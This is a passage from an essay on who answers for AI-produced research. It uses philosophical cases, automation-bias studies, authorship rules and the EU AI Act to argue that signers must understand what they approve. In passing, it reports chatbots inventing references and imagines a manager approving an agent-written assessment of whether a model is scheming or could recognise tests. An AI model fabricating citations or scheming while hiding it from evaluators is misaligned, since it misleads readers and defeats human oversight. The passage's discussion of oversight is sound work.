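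Matilda knows this because a reliable colleague told her. But if Derek asks how large the tumour is, or whether the scans could mean something else, she cannot answer. Lackey concludes that Matilda's assertion is improper even though she knows it is true. An expert who speaks as an expert should have some grasp of the grounds for what she says, and Matilda has only what Lackey calls isolated second-hand knowledge, a single fact she accepts on another person's word.

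A manager at an AI company may have to approve a safety assessment that agents largely wrote. If she announces that the next model is very unlikely to be scheming, and knows only that the agents reached this conclusion, she is in Matilda's position. A regulator may ask her whether the model could have recognised the tests. If she has to ask the agents, the regulator might as well have asked them directly. An author who publishes an assistant's analysis she cannot follow will have the same problem when a reviewer asks why she excluded six patients.

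None of Hardwig's physicists could have answered most questions about their paper alone, either. But Dana could have asked Ben, who had counted the events, just as Matilda can telephone Nancy. Lackey's requirement is more plausible if a team can meet it together, but the manager still fails it if nobody at the company can explain the agents' reasoning.

A defender of Williamson can reply that Matilda has failed as a doctor rather than as a speaker. She does nothing wrong if she tells a nurse in the corridor, "Derek has pancreatic cancer," although she knows no more there than in the consulting room. The nurse is entitled to expect less from her than a patient is. Matthew Benton has also questioned whether cases about experts can test a general rule of assertion. The defender's reply seems right, but it does little to excuse authors and managers, because they also sign in a role that entitles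 others to expect more from them.

Matilda could easily have avoided the problem by saying, "My colleague has read your scans, and her diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. She'll explain them to you this afternoon." Similarly, an author can write that an AI system produced the analysis and nobody on the team has checked it. She knows this is true, and her readers can decide what to do about it. A similar disclosure wouldn't solve the manager's problem, because her approval is a decision to go ahead, and the company wanted her judgement on whether it should.

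### When ignorance is an excuse

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that someone is responsible for what she did only if she had control over it and was aware of what she was doing. The Hong Kong student had control, since nothing stopped her from looking up the references. But if she thought they were real, she did not know that she was submitting false ones.

Whether this excuses her depends on why she didn't know. In 1983 Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know of the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful act from the earlier "benighting" act that kept him ignorant, and asks how far blame for the earlier act carries over to the later one. The student's benighting act was skipping the check. In a case like hers, deferring to the AI is the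 fault, so it doesn't excuse her.

Gideon Rosen has raised a difficulty for this way of assigning blame. If the doctor did not realise that he ought to read the journal, we have to ask whether he was to blame for not realising it, and so on back until we find a moment when he did something he knew to be wrong. Rosen suspects that we can seldom be confident of finding one. Few people would fully accept his argument, since it would excuse nearly all carelessness. But it does suggest a use for publishers' rules. If a journal tells every author to verify what an AI tool has produced, an author cannot easily say later that she didn't realise she should.

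Some authors check their work and still miss an error. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that such tools invent references, so he checked every one, but he missed a fake that an editor at the journal then questioned. As the author, he was responsible for correcting the mistake, but it would be harsh to blame him for it.

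Topaz later led a search of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team found invented references in some of them, and journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of those papers. So in practice, an author who publishes without checking is unlikely to be held accountable.

### Blame without control

The manager is harder to judge than the student. She knows that the agents make mistakes, but she may be unable to find the one that matters. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for it because they can predict and control what it does. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it was built, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed for the result.

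This gap is narrower than it may seem. Nobody could have predicted which references the AI tool would invent, but the student could have predicted that it might invent some, and she could have caught them. Peters argues that people can answer for an opaque system if they control it well enough, and that is convincing in this case. A real gap requires an error of a kind that nobody could have foreseen or found by checking. A safety assessment may well contain such errors, but the manager still decided to rely on it, and others can ask her to defend that decision.

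Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which people blame someone who could have done very little. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a *moral* crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Automation had left them with little practice at this, but much of the discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

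The Hong Kong authors had ample time to check their references, so they were not in a crumple zone. A person who has to approve the work of AI agents could easily be in one. The agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment study made 1,601 attempts, and a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If her employer gave her two days and then dismissed her for missing a mistake, her signature would have served mainly to shift the blame to her.

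### What a human signature adds

Organisations usually ask for a person's signature because they expect her to catch some of the errors. How many she catches depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

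| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Suppose an AI system produces 100 results, five of them wrong, and a person reviews each one before approving it. If she corrects the wrong ones as often as the most experienced radiologists did, between two and three errors will remain. If she corrects them only as often as the inexperienced group did, four will remain.

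We can't apply these figures directly to a research team. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than users would accept from a real product, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The effect can also be much smaller. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, both groups switched to wrong AI advice less than a tenth of the time.

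The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The role of accountability is some reason to make a named person sign off on a result. But the report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

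*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. Showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more. This is a problem for anyone approving AI-run research, because they are under the most pressure to approve an argument without checking it when it is long and difficult.

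People may also lose the ability to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a study of experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, looking for growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared procedures done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

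Beginners who rely on an assistant may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Part of the quiz covered finding errors in code, which anyone who approves AI-written code has to do.

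### The current rules

The usual authorship rules bar AI systems from authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many journals use, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. Springer Nature also forbids listing a language model as an author.

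Conference organisers hold the human authors wholly responsible. NeurIPS makes authors fully responsible for text, figures and references, including verifying citations. Penalties under its code of ethics can include withdrawing a paper's published status. The 2026 rules of ICLR, another large AI conference, also require authors to disclose any use of a language model. None of these rules excuses an author because the AI seemed reliable.

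The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research are non-binding. In the first edition, from 2024, the Commission told researchers that they remain responsible for their scientific output, should say which AI tools they have used substantially, and should avoid relying on such tools in peer review. A fourth edition came out in October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni describe such guidance as resting mainly on accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification.

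Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If organisations followed these rules, far fewer people would end up in moral crumple zones.

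But the rules would not have covered the fertility paper or the manager's approval. Neither writing a paper nor researching AI safety is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The Act also exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. A general assistant does not qualify just because a scientist uses it, but Article 14 still applies only if she uses it for something high-risk. Other articles require the developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the risks, but don't require whoever signs the assessment to understand it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

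### What researchers may hand over

The authorship rules say who must answer for AI-produced work, but offer little help in deciding which work to hand over. Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers should hand a task to AI only if their community can still explain the results, defend them and challenge them without its help, and won't lose the skills for doing so.
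2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

They intend the test to apply even if AI becomes more accurate than people at every part of research. Formatting references would pass easily, because nobody's understanding of a paper depends on it. Citing work that one has not understood would fail, and they suggest that papers mark which references the authors have read and understood and which they have only consulted. They allow the most delegation in checking whether results reproduce, as long as the researchers understand the work being checked. They allow much less in interpretation, where a named author has to answer for each conclusion.

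A rule that researchers must think about their results before asking an AI system would be hard to enforce, because nobody can see whether they did. Heidari and Mohseni would instead test whether a researcher can answer for the work without AI, in replies to reviewers, talks and examinations. This is a much better check than a signature. Lackey asks roughly the same of Matilda, and the manager would fail the test if she had only the agents' conclusion.

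Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. Claude also added about 120 works to her original list of 18, and she states that she verified every citation against its source. By her own standard, it does not matter that an AI system suggested the wording, as long as she can explain and defend it.

Insisting on understanding takes time, and in medicine people can die because of delays. If AI systems could find a cure years sooner by working in ways nobody can follow, slowing them down seems wrong. Heidari and Mohseni reply to this objection that, as with lithium, patients need not wait for anyone to explain a treatment that has passed its trials. They add that acting on what nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct what goes wrong. In the extreme case, they think humanity's survival depends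 on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.

These replies do not fully answer the objection, because the test also restricts how researchers may look for the cure. Heidari and Mohseni therefore allow an "urgent-need track", on which AI could take over even the investigation and interpretation, though people would still choose the goals. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to use the track, researchers must disclose its use, and the results must get priority for later explanation. Heidari and Mohseni concede that some cost remains, since money spent on explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. The democratic decision could also take months in an emergency, unless governments had agreed in advance when the track would apply.

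The manager might want to use this track as well, arguing that rival companies will not wait for her to understand the agents' research. But understanding is harder to do without in her case, because a drug that nobody understands has at least passed a trial, while no trial can show that a very capable AI system is safe before it is deployed. Heidari and Mohseni would also want the people who would bear the risk to decide, rather than her or her company, and they would want the company to say openly that it was going ahead without anyone understanding the case for safety.
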